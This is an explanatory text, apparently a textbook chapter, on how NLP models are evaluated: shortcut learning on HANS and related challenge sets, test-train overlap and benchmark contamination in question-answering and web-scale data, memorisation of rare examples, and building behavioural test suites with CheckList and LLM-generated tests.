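Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, developed a general method for finding out why a model fails on a challenge set, meaning a test set built to expose weaknesses. The tester takes a trained model, fine-tunes it on a few examples from the challenge set, and scores it again on both the original test and the challenge test. There are three main outcomes:

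- The model now does well on both. The original training data probably lacked variety.
- Neither score changes much. The model itself probably has a weakness.
- The score on the original test falls. The two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because one of them has artifacts of its own.

One of the challenge sets Liu and colleagues used also concerned word overlap, though they did not use HANS. In this set, "and true is true" is added to the end of each MultiNLI hypothesis, which reduces the overlap without changing the correct label. After fine-tuning on 100 such examples, ESIM recovered over 90% of the accuracy it had lost and still did well on ordinary MultiNLI. Fine-tuning on misspelled sentences barely helped.

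On a set of questions about numbers, ESIM closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, but its accuracy on MultiNLI dropped substantially. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. In 35% of the set, the hypothesis contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those examples had the label "neutral". A model can therefore close the gap quickly by learning a shortcut in the challenge set, so testers also need examples of a kind the model has not been trained on, like the withheld templates in HANS.

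### One hundred copies of BERT

BERT's score of 0% on subject–object swaps came from a single trained copy. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the last layer, which produces the label.

| Test | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
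|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, held-out examples | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, subject–object swaps | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, all non-implied overlap pairs | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, non-implied subsequence pairs | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, non-implied constituent pairs | 3% | 13% | 24% |

All the copies did badly on the subsequence and constituent pairs, so the original finding about those shortcuts holds. How strongly a copy relied on lexical overlap depended largely on chance. A developer could not have picked out the better copies from MultiNLI scores alone, because all 100 scores were within 1.2 points of each other.

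McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well, and that small random differences determine which one a copy reaches. A later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. It reports that the copies that use grammar and the copies that ignore word order lie in separate basins, so gradually changing one kind into the other would pass through models that fit the training data less well.

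The variation between runs remains a problem for attempts to train the shortcut away. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT trained normally got 9.5% of the non-implied overlap pairs right. Giving less weight to examples that a shortcut can solve, as Mathew did with SNLI, raised accuracy to about 40% when the shortcuts were single words. Accuracy rose to 54% when the shortcuts also included features of the premise and hypothesis together, such as the ratio of their lengths. But the 54% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 19 points, so a developer could not count on getting it.

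### Larger models on HANS

Large models can answer NLI questions from a prompt, without fine-tuning on MultiNLI. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them on pairs from HANS. When the first sentence did not imply the second, GPT-4 was right on 100% of the overlap pairs, 73.5% of the subsequence pairs and 80% of the constituent pairs. LLaMA2-Chat-13B was right on only 42%, 6% and 1%, but it was almost always right when the first sentence did imply the second. This pattern is close to BERT's.

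Worked examples could make the problem worse. When Yuan and colleagues put three MultiNLI examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's score on the non-implied overlap pairs fell from 84% to 39%, while its score on the implied ones rose from 70% to 93%. Three examples are too few to teach a new shortcut, so they probably made GPT-3.5 more likely to answer "implies". GPT-4's score on the non-implied overlap pairs hardly changed.

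GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI when Min and colleagues tested it without worked examples. Adding a structured diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised the HANS score to 87% but cut the MultiNLI score to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, and GPT-4o rejected more hypotheses, including many correct ones. A higher score on HANS is therefore weak evidence of better understanding unless accuracy holds up on pairs where the first sentence does imply the second and on ordinary examples.

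HANS has been public since 2019, so large models might have been trained on it. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues searched the training text of two Llama-style models they had built and found almost no trace of HANS. They also found that Llama and Mistral models did poorly on HANS without worked examples, but improved with examples and with size. Small models still do poorly. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, which has about a billion parameters, scored 52% even with worked examples.

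### The same grammar with a different meaning

The pairs in HANS reuse the same words in different grammatical roles. *Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) compares sentences that have the same grammatical form but different meanings. "He hammered the metal flat" and "I bought the apples fresh" both consist of a subject, a verb, an object and an adjective. Hammering made the metal flat, but buying the apples did not make them fresh. Linguists call a pairing of form and meaning a construction.

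The researchers wrote 435 NLI items about common constructions, many with unusual words. For example, "I brushed my hair smooth" implies that the brushing caused the hair to be smooth. They then wrote 99 items in which the same form has another, probably less common, meaning. In one of these, "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" contradicts "Burying the scholars caused them to be alive."

| | Common constructions | Same form, other meaning |
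|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 58% |
| o1 (preview version) | 90% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74% | 52% |
| Human annotators | 90% | 83% |

GPT-4o wrongly answered that "I bought the apples fresh" contradicts "The apples were completely fresh before I bought them." Scivetti and colleagues think the models fall back on the more common meaning, and this error fits that explanation. But the models did not always do this. The researchers wrote hypotheses to test both meanings of each premise, and a model that always used the common meaning would have got nearly all of them wrong.

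The set has only 99 items, but o1's drop of 44 points is much too large to be chance. The human figure is less reliable because it measures how often a second author agreed with the original labels, not how well ordinary readers would do. The 17% disagreement also suggests that some labels are debatable. The researchers had no access to the models' training data, so they had to assume which meanings were rarer in it.

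Models can also use plausibility as a shortcut, which HANS prevented by keeping every sentence plausible. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested models with questions about sentences such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", with up to six clauses nested inside one another. Half of the sentences described likely events and half unlikely ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter.

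Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did about equally well on likely and unlikely events when the sentences had one or two nested clauses. With three or more, they did better on the likely events, and with six the average gap was over nine points. The models seem to rely more on what usually happens as the grammar gets harder to follow. However, the likely and unlikely sentences use different words, and some of the unlikely ones contain odd phrases such as "trumpeted at", which may account for part of the gap. Versions of the models that reason step by step before answering were more accurate, but in their written reasoning they still sometimes chose the likely event over the one the sentence described.

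## Test questions that repeat the training questions

Like the airline's random test set, real benchmarks can reward a model for copying the answer to the closest training example. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) measured how often this was possible in three widely used datasets, and how much it contributed to the scores of seven systems.

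Natural Questions, WebQuestions and TriviaQA contain short factual questions that a system must answer without being given a passage. The questions in the first two came from search-engine queries, and those in TriviaQA came from trivia websites. All three datasets had random splits and no exact duplicate questions, so a search for identical questions would have found no problem.

### Repeated questions and repeated answers

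Lewis and colleagues looked for two kinds of overlap, which leave three groups of test questions:

- Question overlap: a training question asks the same thing in other words and has the same answer.
- Answer overlap only: the answer also belongs to some training question, but no training question asks the same thing.
- No overlap: the answer does not appear among the training answers.

A program can find repeated answers by comparing them while ignoring capitals, punctuation and words like "the". It cannot reliably recognise reworded questions, so three annotators checked 1,000 test questions from each dataset by hand. For each, they read up to 50 training questions with the same or a similar answer and marked any that asked the same thing. A test question counted as new if no training question had a similar answer. Two people annotated a sample of 100 questions and agreed on 93% of them.

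| Dataset | Test questions repeated in training | Test answers repeated in training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

In a sample of 100 repeats, 81 differed from the training question by only a word or two, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Another 14 required some skill at recognising paraphrases, and five required more. In one of the harder cases, the test question is which North Sea island was home to both St Aidan and St Cuthbert. The training question is where Aidan founded a monastery, and it includes the detail that a folk-rock band has the same name as the island.

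In a few of the pairs, the questions differ in meaning. The annotators matched a WebQuestions question about when the Mets last won the World Series with one about when they won the pennant, the league title, which a team can win without winning the World Series. The dataset gives both questions the same answer, so a model that confused the two would still be marked correct.

### Where the correct answers came from

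The systems fall into three types. Closed-book models, such as BART and the much larger T5-11B, answer from what they learned in training. Open-book systems, such as Fusion-in-Decoder, retrieve text from Wikipedia and then write an answer based on it. The researchers also built a nearest-neighbour lookup, which finds the most similar training question and returns its answer, so it can only give answers that are in the training set.

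On Natural Questions, 32.5% of the test questions are repeats. Subtracting these from the 63.6% with repeated answers leaves 31.1% with only the answer repeated, and the other 36.4% have no overlap. A system's total should therefore be close to a weighted average of its three scores:

total ≈ 0.325 × (question overlap) + 0.311 × (answer overlap only) + 0.364 × (no overlap)

For BART this gives 22.0 + 3.2 + 0.3 = 25.4 after rounding. The last two columns below come from the same calculation.

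| System | Question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap | Reported total | Rebuilt total | Correct answers from repeated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 24.7 | 91% |
| BART | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 26.5 | 25.4 | 86% |
| T5-11B | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 | 36.6 | 35.4 | 71% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 51.4 | 50.8 | 46% |

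The rebuilt totals match the reported ones only approximately because the share of repeated questions comes from the sample of 1,000, while the reported totals cover all 3,610 test questions. All four rebuilt totals are slightly too low, so the sampled questions may have been a little harder than the rest.

BART did no better overall than the lookup, and its score on each of the three groups was close to the lookup's. Lewis and colleagues conclude that BART could only memorise question–answer pairs. This is a fair description of BART, which almost never found an answer it had not seen in fine-tuning, but not of closed-book models in general, since T5-11B got 9.4% of the no-overlap questions right.

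Fusion-in-Decoder beat BART by 25 points overall, but questions repeated from the training set accounted for only about one of those points. The two systems would have scored nearly the same on a test set made entirely of repeats.

These figures do not show how much each system's score would fall without the repeated questions. Questions with no overlap tend to have rarer answers, because common answers, such as countries and famous people, are likely to appear in the training set. These questions would probably be harder even for a system that had memorised none of its training questions, which may partly explain Fusion-in-Decoder's fall from 71.3 to 34.5. A researcher could separate the two effects by deleting the repeated questions from the training set, retraining the system, and measuring how far its score on the matching test questions fell.

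It is also reasonable for a question-answering system to recall answers, because people often ask search engines the same questions. Lewis and colleagues list recall as the most basic ability such a system should have. But a single overall score mixes recall with the ability to answer new questions.

The no-overlap group contains different kinds of questions. *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (2021) breaks each question into parts and checks where those parts appear in the training set. If the training set contains "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" and "Who first played Macbeth?", then "Who wrote *Macbeth*?" is a new combination of familiar parts, while a question about a play missing from the training set involves a new entity.

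### Splitting a test set by similarity

Manual annotation is slow, so Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, used a program to measure overlap. It works in four steps:

1. Count the words in each example, leaving out very common ones.
2. Compare a test example with every training example, using the cosine similarity of their word counts. This is 100% if two texts contain the same words in the same proportions, and 0% if they share none.
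3. Keep the highest of these scores, which belongs to the best match.
4. Repeat for every test example and average the results.

The method does not account for meaning. It scores "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" as 100% similar, because "not" is one of the words it leaves out.

AIMed is a biomedical dataset in which a model has to decide whether a sentence reports an interaction between two proteins. A sentence that names several proteins appears as several examples that differ only in which two proteins are marked. A random split can put some of these near-copies in the training set and others in the test set. Elangovan and colleagues compared a random split with one that kept all the examples from each document together.

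| | Random split | Split by document |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to best match | 97% | 67% |
| The same, using three-word sequences | 73% | 21% |
| F1 of BioBERT | 77.9 | 64.4 |
| F1 of a recurrent network | 71.7 | 58.7 |
| F1 of a convolutional network | 69.9 | 56.1 |

F1 combines the share of reported interactions that are real with the share of real interactions that are found. BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text, lost 13.5 points, and the other two models lost about as much. The ranking of the three models did not change, which fits Hardt's view that rankings are more reliable than scores.

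The models could not simply have copied labels from the near-copies, because each near-copy is about a different pair of proteins and may have a different label. But a model that has already learned which proteins interact in a sentence has less to work out when the sentence appears again.

Elangovan and colleagues ranked the test examples in four other datasets by similarity to their closest training example, divided them into four equal groups, and scored a fine-tuned BERT on each group.

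| Dataset and measure | Least similar | Second | Third | Most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical names in patents (F1) | 91.3 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 97.3 |
| Gene names (F1) | 75.4 | 79.8 | 82.1 | 85.9 |
| Texts about protein interactions (F1) | 57.6 | 55.9 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| Texts about protein interactions (accuracy) | 88.8 | 82.7 | 79.5 | 77.3 |
| Film reviews, SST-2 (accuracy) | 92.8 | 93.2 | 94.1 | 92.9 |

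Only the first two rows show a steady rise. Accuracy on the protein-interaction texts falls as similarity rises, even though F1 is slightly higher in the more similar half. Elangovan and colleagues suspect that the mix of labels causes this, since half the training texts but only about 15% of the test texts report an interaction. For film reviews, similarity makes almost no difference. One likely reason is that shared words are a poor guide to opinion, as the "good movie" example shows.

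Even for gene names, F1 did not always rise with similarity to the training set. When the researchers used fixed similarity bands in place of equal groups, F1 rose from 74.5 to 87.1 over the first three bands, then fell to 78.5 for sentences at least 75% similar to a training sentence. That band held only 47 of the 5,000 test sentences, many of them scraps such as "Copyright 1999 Academic Press." Six sentences caused the drop. All six appeared word for word in the training set, yet BERT still missed the genes in them, so repeating a training example in the test does not guarantee that the model will recall the answer.

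### The case for memorising rare examples

Researchers who study overlap treat memorisation mainly as a source of inflated scores. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that a model sometimes has to memorise to do well on new data.

Most categories contain many subgroups. Pictures of birds, for example, include different species seen from different angles. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. Some of the rare subgroups will have exactly one example in the training set. If nothing else in the data resembles that example, the model can get it right only by memorising its label.

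Whether memorising an example helps on new data depends on how rare its subgroup is. If the subgroup makes up about 1/n of all data, where n is the number of training examples, more members will probably appear in the test, and the memorised example will help with them. If the subgroup is far rarer, or the example is an outlier, memorising it doesn't help. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the model has to memorise the useless examples as well to avoid missing the useful ones.

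Feldman defines memorisation by comparing models trained with and without an example i:

mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

A score near 1 means the model gets the example right only because it was in the training data. A score near 0 means either that the model could have worked out the label from the other examples or that it failed to learn the label at all.

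Feldman also estimates how much not memorising increases a model's error. Suppose there are 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples will then be the only one from their subgroup. Each such example that the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its error rate, where n is the number of training examples. With ten equally common classes, a model that guessed on these examples would get 90% of them wrong, adding 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. This is a large increase, since the best possible error in this setting is about 15%. But the calculation assumes that other subgroups don't help predict the label, which is often untrue of real data.

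Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured memorisation in image classifiers. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% samples of the training data, then compared the networks trained with a given image to those trained without it. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images.

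They also searched CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, for memorised training images that raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 points. They found 1,015 such pairs of training and test images, involving 8.9% of the test images. As Feldman's argument predicts, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5% without the training images in these pairs, and nearly all the loss came from the paired test images.

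But some of the benefit came from flawed test data. In the pairs with the strongest effects, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photos from the same series, the same problem Lewis and colleagues found in questions. These pairs made up fewer than a fifth of the total. Most of the others showed similar scenes photographed separately, so they are better evidence that memorising rare examples helps with new ones.

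*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) tested the idea on text, using an approximation of the memorisation score that avoids retraining. The most memorised film reviews were unusual. In the most memorised tenth of negative reviews, 35.8% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23.2% in all negative reviews. In SNLI, one highly memorised example required the model to treat a keyboard as a piano, and that pair of words occurred only twice in the training data.

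Removing the most memorised 30% of the SST-2 reviews lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. Many of the memorised reviews praise part of a film before condemning the whole, or the reverse. A model could learn from them how contrast works in general, and losing those examples could also explain the small difference. The result therefore supports keeping unusual examples, but it is weaker evidence that the model benefits from memorising them individually.

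Feldman's score can also miss memorisation. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that two near-identical training examples both get low scores, because when one is removed the model can still learn from the other. This matters for data like Natural Questions, where each repeated test question had 2.8 matching training questions on average. A model could recall the answer from any of them, and none would look memorised.

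Later research is divided on whether memorising helps. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's case, arguing that a model can combine memorised rare examples to handle combinations it has never seen. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) trained language models on strings from artificial grammars. They counted a string as memorised once a model predicted it better than it ever did when trained without that string. The models had already memorised some training strings by the time they performed best on new ones.

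Some memorisation is therefore unavoidable under ordinary training, but that does not make it useful. When Ghosh and colleagues temporarily dropped strings a model had already learned from the training data, the model memorised less and often did better on new strings.

### Overlap in web-scale training data

Lewis and colleagues had to search at most about 79,000 training questions per dataset. A modern language model trains on trillions of words, and researchers have recently built tools to search text on that scale. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search engine covering about 46 terabytes of text, which its developers used to check 24 benchmarks. For each test item, they took every 50-character string that begins at the start of a word and searched for exact matches. They called an item "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings appeared in the collection.

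| Benchmark | The Pile (text to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Web crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |

In DCLM-baseline, 83% of the dirty items appeared with their correct answers in the benchmark's format. In the 2025 crawl, 58% did, and another 30% had the question but no answer.

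A model may not have memorised a question that appears in its training data. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) compared the output of the Pythia models with word patterns in their training text. The output followed those patterns significantly on TriviaQA but not in translation, although the models translated better when relevant phrases were more common in training. Overlap therefore matters more for recalling facts than for some other tasks.

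Searches for exact text also miss rewording. Most of the repeats in Natural Questions differ by a word or two, which is enough to make a 50-character search miss a short question. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for items that matched test items in meaning. They covered all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the web text. A program picked the closest candidates for each test item, and a language model judged whether learning to solve each candidate would be enough to solve the test item.

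By this standard, the training data contained a match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Olmo's developers had already filtered out benchmark questions, but standard filters catch few matches of this kind, and the best one removed 6.5% of the CodeForces matches. The MBPP figure is high partly because its exercises are so ordinary. For example, one asks for a function to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain several such functions.

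Spiesberger and colleagues then measured the effect on scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on those puzzles and by the same amount on the other half. The model had learned something about MuSR puzzles in general, so a split like the one Lewis and colleagues used would not have exposed the gain. Accuracy on another set of mystery puzzles stayed flat. The researchers call this shallow generalisation but concede that Olmo 3 scored near chance on that set, which makes it a poor check.

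In a more realistic version, each of the chosen puzzles had four reworked copies among 10,000 training examples, a rate based on how often MBPP matches occurred in the Olmo data. Olmo 3 and two Qwen models were 10 to 11 points more accurate on the unseen puzzles than after training on clean data. However, the copies together made up 5% of the training examples, and part of Olmo's gap arose because its accuracy fell after training on clean data.

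*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that reworded GPQA questions had entered the training data of a model called Soofi S. The model's scores had risen slowly during training, and its developers could not tell this rise from real improvement. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models released in November 2026, reports a scan of all their training data for sequences of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) shared with test questions. The scan found little contamination, but the paper acknowledges that this method cannot find paraphrased or translated questions.

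Outsiders cannot run any of these searches when a company keeps its training data private. They have to look for signs of memorisation in the model's answers, for example by rewriting benchmark questions and checking whether accuracy falls.

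## CheckList: how the test suite is built and scored

A tester who cannot search a model's training data can still write new sentences and see how the model handles them. HANS did this for one task and three shortcuts its makers already suspected. CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues, applies to many tasks and lists abilities to check, including some the tester might not have thought of. Free software then generates the test sentences.

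### A grid of capabilities and test types

The tester starts by drawing a grid. Each row is a capability, meaning something a model must be able to do with language to perform the task. Each column is a type of test. The tester writes one or more tests for each cell and leaves a cell empty if no sensible test fits. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest at least these ten capabilities:

| Capability | What it covers | Example |
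|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and parts of speech | Words that matter for the task | "That cabin crew is extraordinary" is positive. |
| Taxonomy | Synonyms, antonyms and categories | Becoming "more vocal" is the same as becoming "more outspoken". |
| Robustness | Typos and irrelevant changes | "No thakns" means "no thanks". |
| Named entities | Names of people and places | Changing Cuba to Canada in a tweet does not change its sentiment. |
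| Fairness | Equal treatment of social groups | "I am a black woman" is neutral. |
| Temporal | The order of events | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" is positive. |
| Negation | Words such as "not" | "The food is not poor" is positive or neutral. |
| Coreference | Whom a pronoun refers to | If Melissa and Antonio are friends and "he is a journalist", the journalist is Antonio. |
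| Semantic role labelling | Who did what to whom | "Does Anna love Benjamin?" means "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" |
| Logic | Consistency between answers | If question A duplicates question B, then B duplicates A. |

Testers are supposed to add the capabilities their own task needs. In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested an offensive-content detector. They kept negation and robustness, and added insults, calls for violence, sexual content and requests for dangerous information.

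The columns of the grid are the three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, all aimed at one behaviour.
- An invariance test changes an input in a way that should leave the model's answer the same.
- A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction.

### Unit tests and metamorphic tests

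Minimum functionality tests are modelled on unit tests in software engineering, which check one small piece of a program at a time. A unit test for an addition function, for example, might check that it returns 5 when given 2 and 3. The examples in minimum functionality tests are deliberately easy, because a model may get a long review right by relying on a cue somewhere in it, while a five-word sentence leaves little room for such cues.

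Invariance and directional tests come from metamorphic testing, which programmers use when they don't know what the correct output is. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search engine. Nobody knows how many results a search for "software" should return, but it should return more than a search for "software testing". If it returns fewer, the search engine has a fault.

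Racharak and colleagues write the expected relation as

P(f(x)) = g(P(x))

where P is the model, x is the original input, f is the change to the input, and g is the effect this should have on the output. In an invariance test, g leaves the output as it was. CheckList's directional tests are often looser than this equation, because they may require only that a score does not rise.

These tests need no labelled data because they compare two outputs of the same model. Ribeiro and colleagues ran them on unlabelled airline tweets. For example, changing the destination in a tweet from Cuba to Canada should not change the predicted sentiment. However, a model can be wrong both times and still pass. A model that calls every tweet neutral passes every invariance test, so a suite also needs tests with known answers.

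### Pass conditions

Let ŷ(x) be the label the model gives to input x, and let x′ be the changed input. Let p be the probability of the label the model gave at first, and s the model's score for positive sentiment. A case passes under these conditions:

| Test | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | ŷ(x) is the correct label, or one of the acceptable labels |
| Invariance | ŷ(x′) = ŷ(x), or \|p(x′) − p(x)\| ≤ 0.1 |
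| Directional, negative phrase added | s(x′) − s(x) ≤ 0.1 |
| Directional, positive phrase added | s(x) − s(x′) ≤ 0.1 |
| Directional, known new label | ŷ(x′) is the new label |

A model fails an invariance case only if its label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. Labels that flip because the model was almost undecided therefore don't count as failures. A large loss of confidence doesn't count either if the label stays the same, so a model whose probability drops from 0.95 to 0.60 can still pass.

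The last row covers changes that determine the correct label. For example, "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicates, but if the tester changes England to Turkey in only one of them, the correct label becomes "not duplicate".

A test's failure rate is the fraction of its cases that the model fails. Ribeiro and colleagues report this rate separately for each test, so a low rate on typos cannot hide a high one on negation.

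The tester sometimes has to decide how to read a model's output. Two of the sentiment models that Ribeiro and colleagues tested had learned only the labels "positive" and "negative". The researchers counted an answer from these models as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. With a narrower range, the models would have failed on more neutral sentences.

### A small suite for an airline

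Suppose the airline with the repetitive reviews wants to know whether its sentiment model can handle negation. It takes a template from CheckList, "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", and writes a short list for each slot:

- {NEGATION}: didn't, can't say I
- {POS_VERB}: love, like
- {THING}: food, flight, service

The software makes one sentence from each combination of entries, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences. The airline expects "negative" for all of them. The outputs below are invented.

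| Sentence | food | flight | service |
|---|---|---|---|
| I didn't love the … | negative | negative | negative |
| I didn't like the … | negative | negative | negative |
| I can't say I love the … | positive (wrong) | positive (wrong) | positive (wrong) |
| I can't say I like the … | negative | positive (wrong) | negative |

The model fails 4 of the 12 cases, a failure rate of 33%. It gets every sentence with "didn't" right but fails 4 of the 6 with "can't say I". The airline would learn more from this split than from the overall rate.

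In an invariance case, the airline changes "Denver" to "Boston" in the sentence "My flight to Denver was two hours late". The model labels the Denver sentence negative, with a probability of 0.58. It labels the Boston sentence neutral, and the probability of "negative" falls to 0.41. The model fails because the label changed and the probability moved by 0.17. If the probability had fallen only to 0.49, the model would have passed even with a different label.

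In a directional case, the airline adds "I am fed up" to "My bag is still missing". The score for positive sentiment should not go up, and a rise of more than 0.1 counts as a failure. The model fails because its score rises from 0.12 to 0.31. It labels both versions negative, which is correct, so an accuracy score would not show this fault.

### Finding words for the slots

The tester may not think of enough words for a slot, so CheckList can suggest more using RoBERTa, a masked language model, which is trained to predict words hidden in a text. For "I really {mask} the flight", RoBERTa suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", among others. The tester sorts these into positive, negative and neutral lists, which can be reused in other tests. Some slots need no sorting, such as the one in "This is a good {mask}", where almost any noun RoBERTa suggests will work.

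Testers can also use RoBERTa to find replacements for neutral words in real tweets, which gives them invariance cases. For synonyms, CheckList combines RoBERTa's suggestions with WordNet, a database of relations between words, and keeps only synonyms that fit the sentence. The software also includes lists of first names, cities, nationalities and religions.

RoBERTa suggests words that are probable in the sentence, so a tester who relies on it may miss unusual words, which may be the ones a model handles worst.

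### Tests written by language models

Even with these tools, someone has to think of the templates. *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025), citing Bhatt and colleagues, reports that an annotator needs about an hour to write five to seven templates for one or two capabilities. Researchers have tried to save this time by having language models write the tests. The main difficulty is making sure the expected labels are right.

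In AdaTest, a person checks them. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, describe a loop:

1. The user starts with a few tests on one topic.
2. GPT-3 reads about seven of them and writes between 25 and 150 more.
3. The software runs these on the model under test and puts the likeliest failures at the top.
4. The user looks at the top few, accepts the valid ones and rejects the rest.
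5. GPT-3 uses the accepted tests as examples for the next round.

One suggestion was that a model should not call "I am tired of being silenced" negative. The user rejected it because the sentence is negative. AdaTest++, a later version of the tool, also lets the user answer "Not sure" (*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, 2023).

The loop moves towards sentences that the model misclassifies. One user began with "This is not good", which a sentiment model gave a positive score of 0. A few rounds later, the user had reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the model gave a positive score of 0.94.

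Ten people with a background in machine learning tried both AdaTest and CheckList, with eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. This is good evidence that AdaTest finds faults faster, but does not show how common the faults are. AdaTest searches for failures and shows the user little else, so a model's failure rate on AdaTest tests is not comparable with its failure rate on CheckList tests.

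*SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) uses people at a later stage. LLaMA2 7B wrote 100,000 sentences, each starting from five words taken from a dataset. LLaMA2 and the model under test then classified all of them, and the researchers kept the 10,000 on which the two models' probabilities differed most. Annotators looked for patterns in these sentences, wrote templates for the patterns and supplied the labels.

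The annotators found 12 patterns for sentiment. One was "I thought this {NOUN} was {NEG ADJ}. But I was wrong", and the model under test failed 3,731 of the 4,814 sentences made from it (78%). The annotators probably missed some weaknesses, because when LLaMA2 makes the same mistake as the model under test, their probabilities are close and the sentence does not reach the annotators. They also saw that models misread irony but could not turn this into a template. The main text of *SYNTHEVAL* does not compare the method with hand-written suites, so any advantage over them is unknown.

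In *TestAug*, Yang, Haque and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 the description of a CheckList test and three of its sentences, and asked for more. Where GPT-3 often made mistakes, they labelled some of its output as valid or invalid, trained a RoBERTa classifier on those labels, and used it to filter the rest. They then turned new sentences into templates. For example, "No one appreciates that air traffic controller" shares "appreciates" with one of the original sentences, so TestAug can replace that verb with other positive verbs.

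TestAug expanded 29 sentiment templates to 1,470. Yang and colleagues calculate that this saved 98% of the manual effort, but they count only templates and leave out the time spent judging GPT-3's output. The new sentences were also more varied than CheckList's, scoring 0.63 against 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how similar the sentences in a suite are to one another.

To find out which suite reveals more faults, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on each suite and tested them on held-out cases from both. On duplicate questions, BERT failed 6.2% of these cases after training on CheckList and 0.5% after training on TestAug. On sentiment, it failed 9.0% and 8.3%, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. TestAug's suite was larger and may have supplied most of the held-out cases, which would favour a model trained on it.

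AutoTestForge leaves people out almost entirely. A large model, such as GPT-4, writes the templates, the word lists and the labels. Five smaller models then vote on each case:

- If all five agree with the label, AutoTestForge drops the case as too easy.
- If three or four agree, it keeps the case.
- If two or fewer agree, GPT-3.5 rewrites the case.

AutoTestForge then makes further versions by substituting synonyms, adding typos, adding personal details such as nationality, and making edits designed to fool a model. Four sentiment models failed an average of 30.9% of the resulting cases, compared with 16.0% of CheckList's and 17.8% of TestAug's.

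Dropping the easy cases raises the failure rate even if the tests are no better. Suppose a model fails 100 of 1,000 cases, or 10%. If the filter removes 600 cases that the model passes, the failure rate rises to 25%, or 100 of 400. Four of the eight models that Xing and colleagues tested, across sentiment and sentence similarity, were also among the voters, and every case dropped from their tests was one they had passed.

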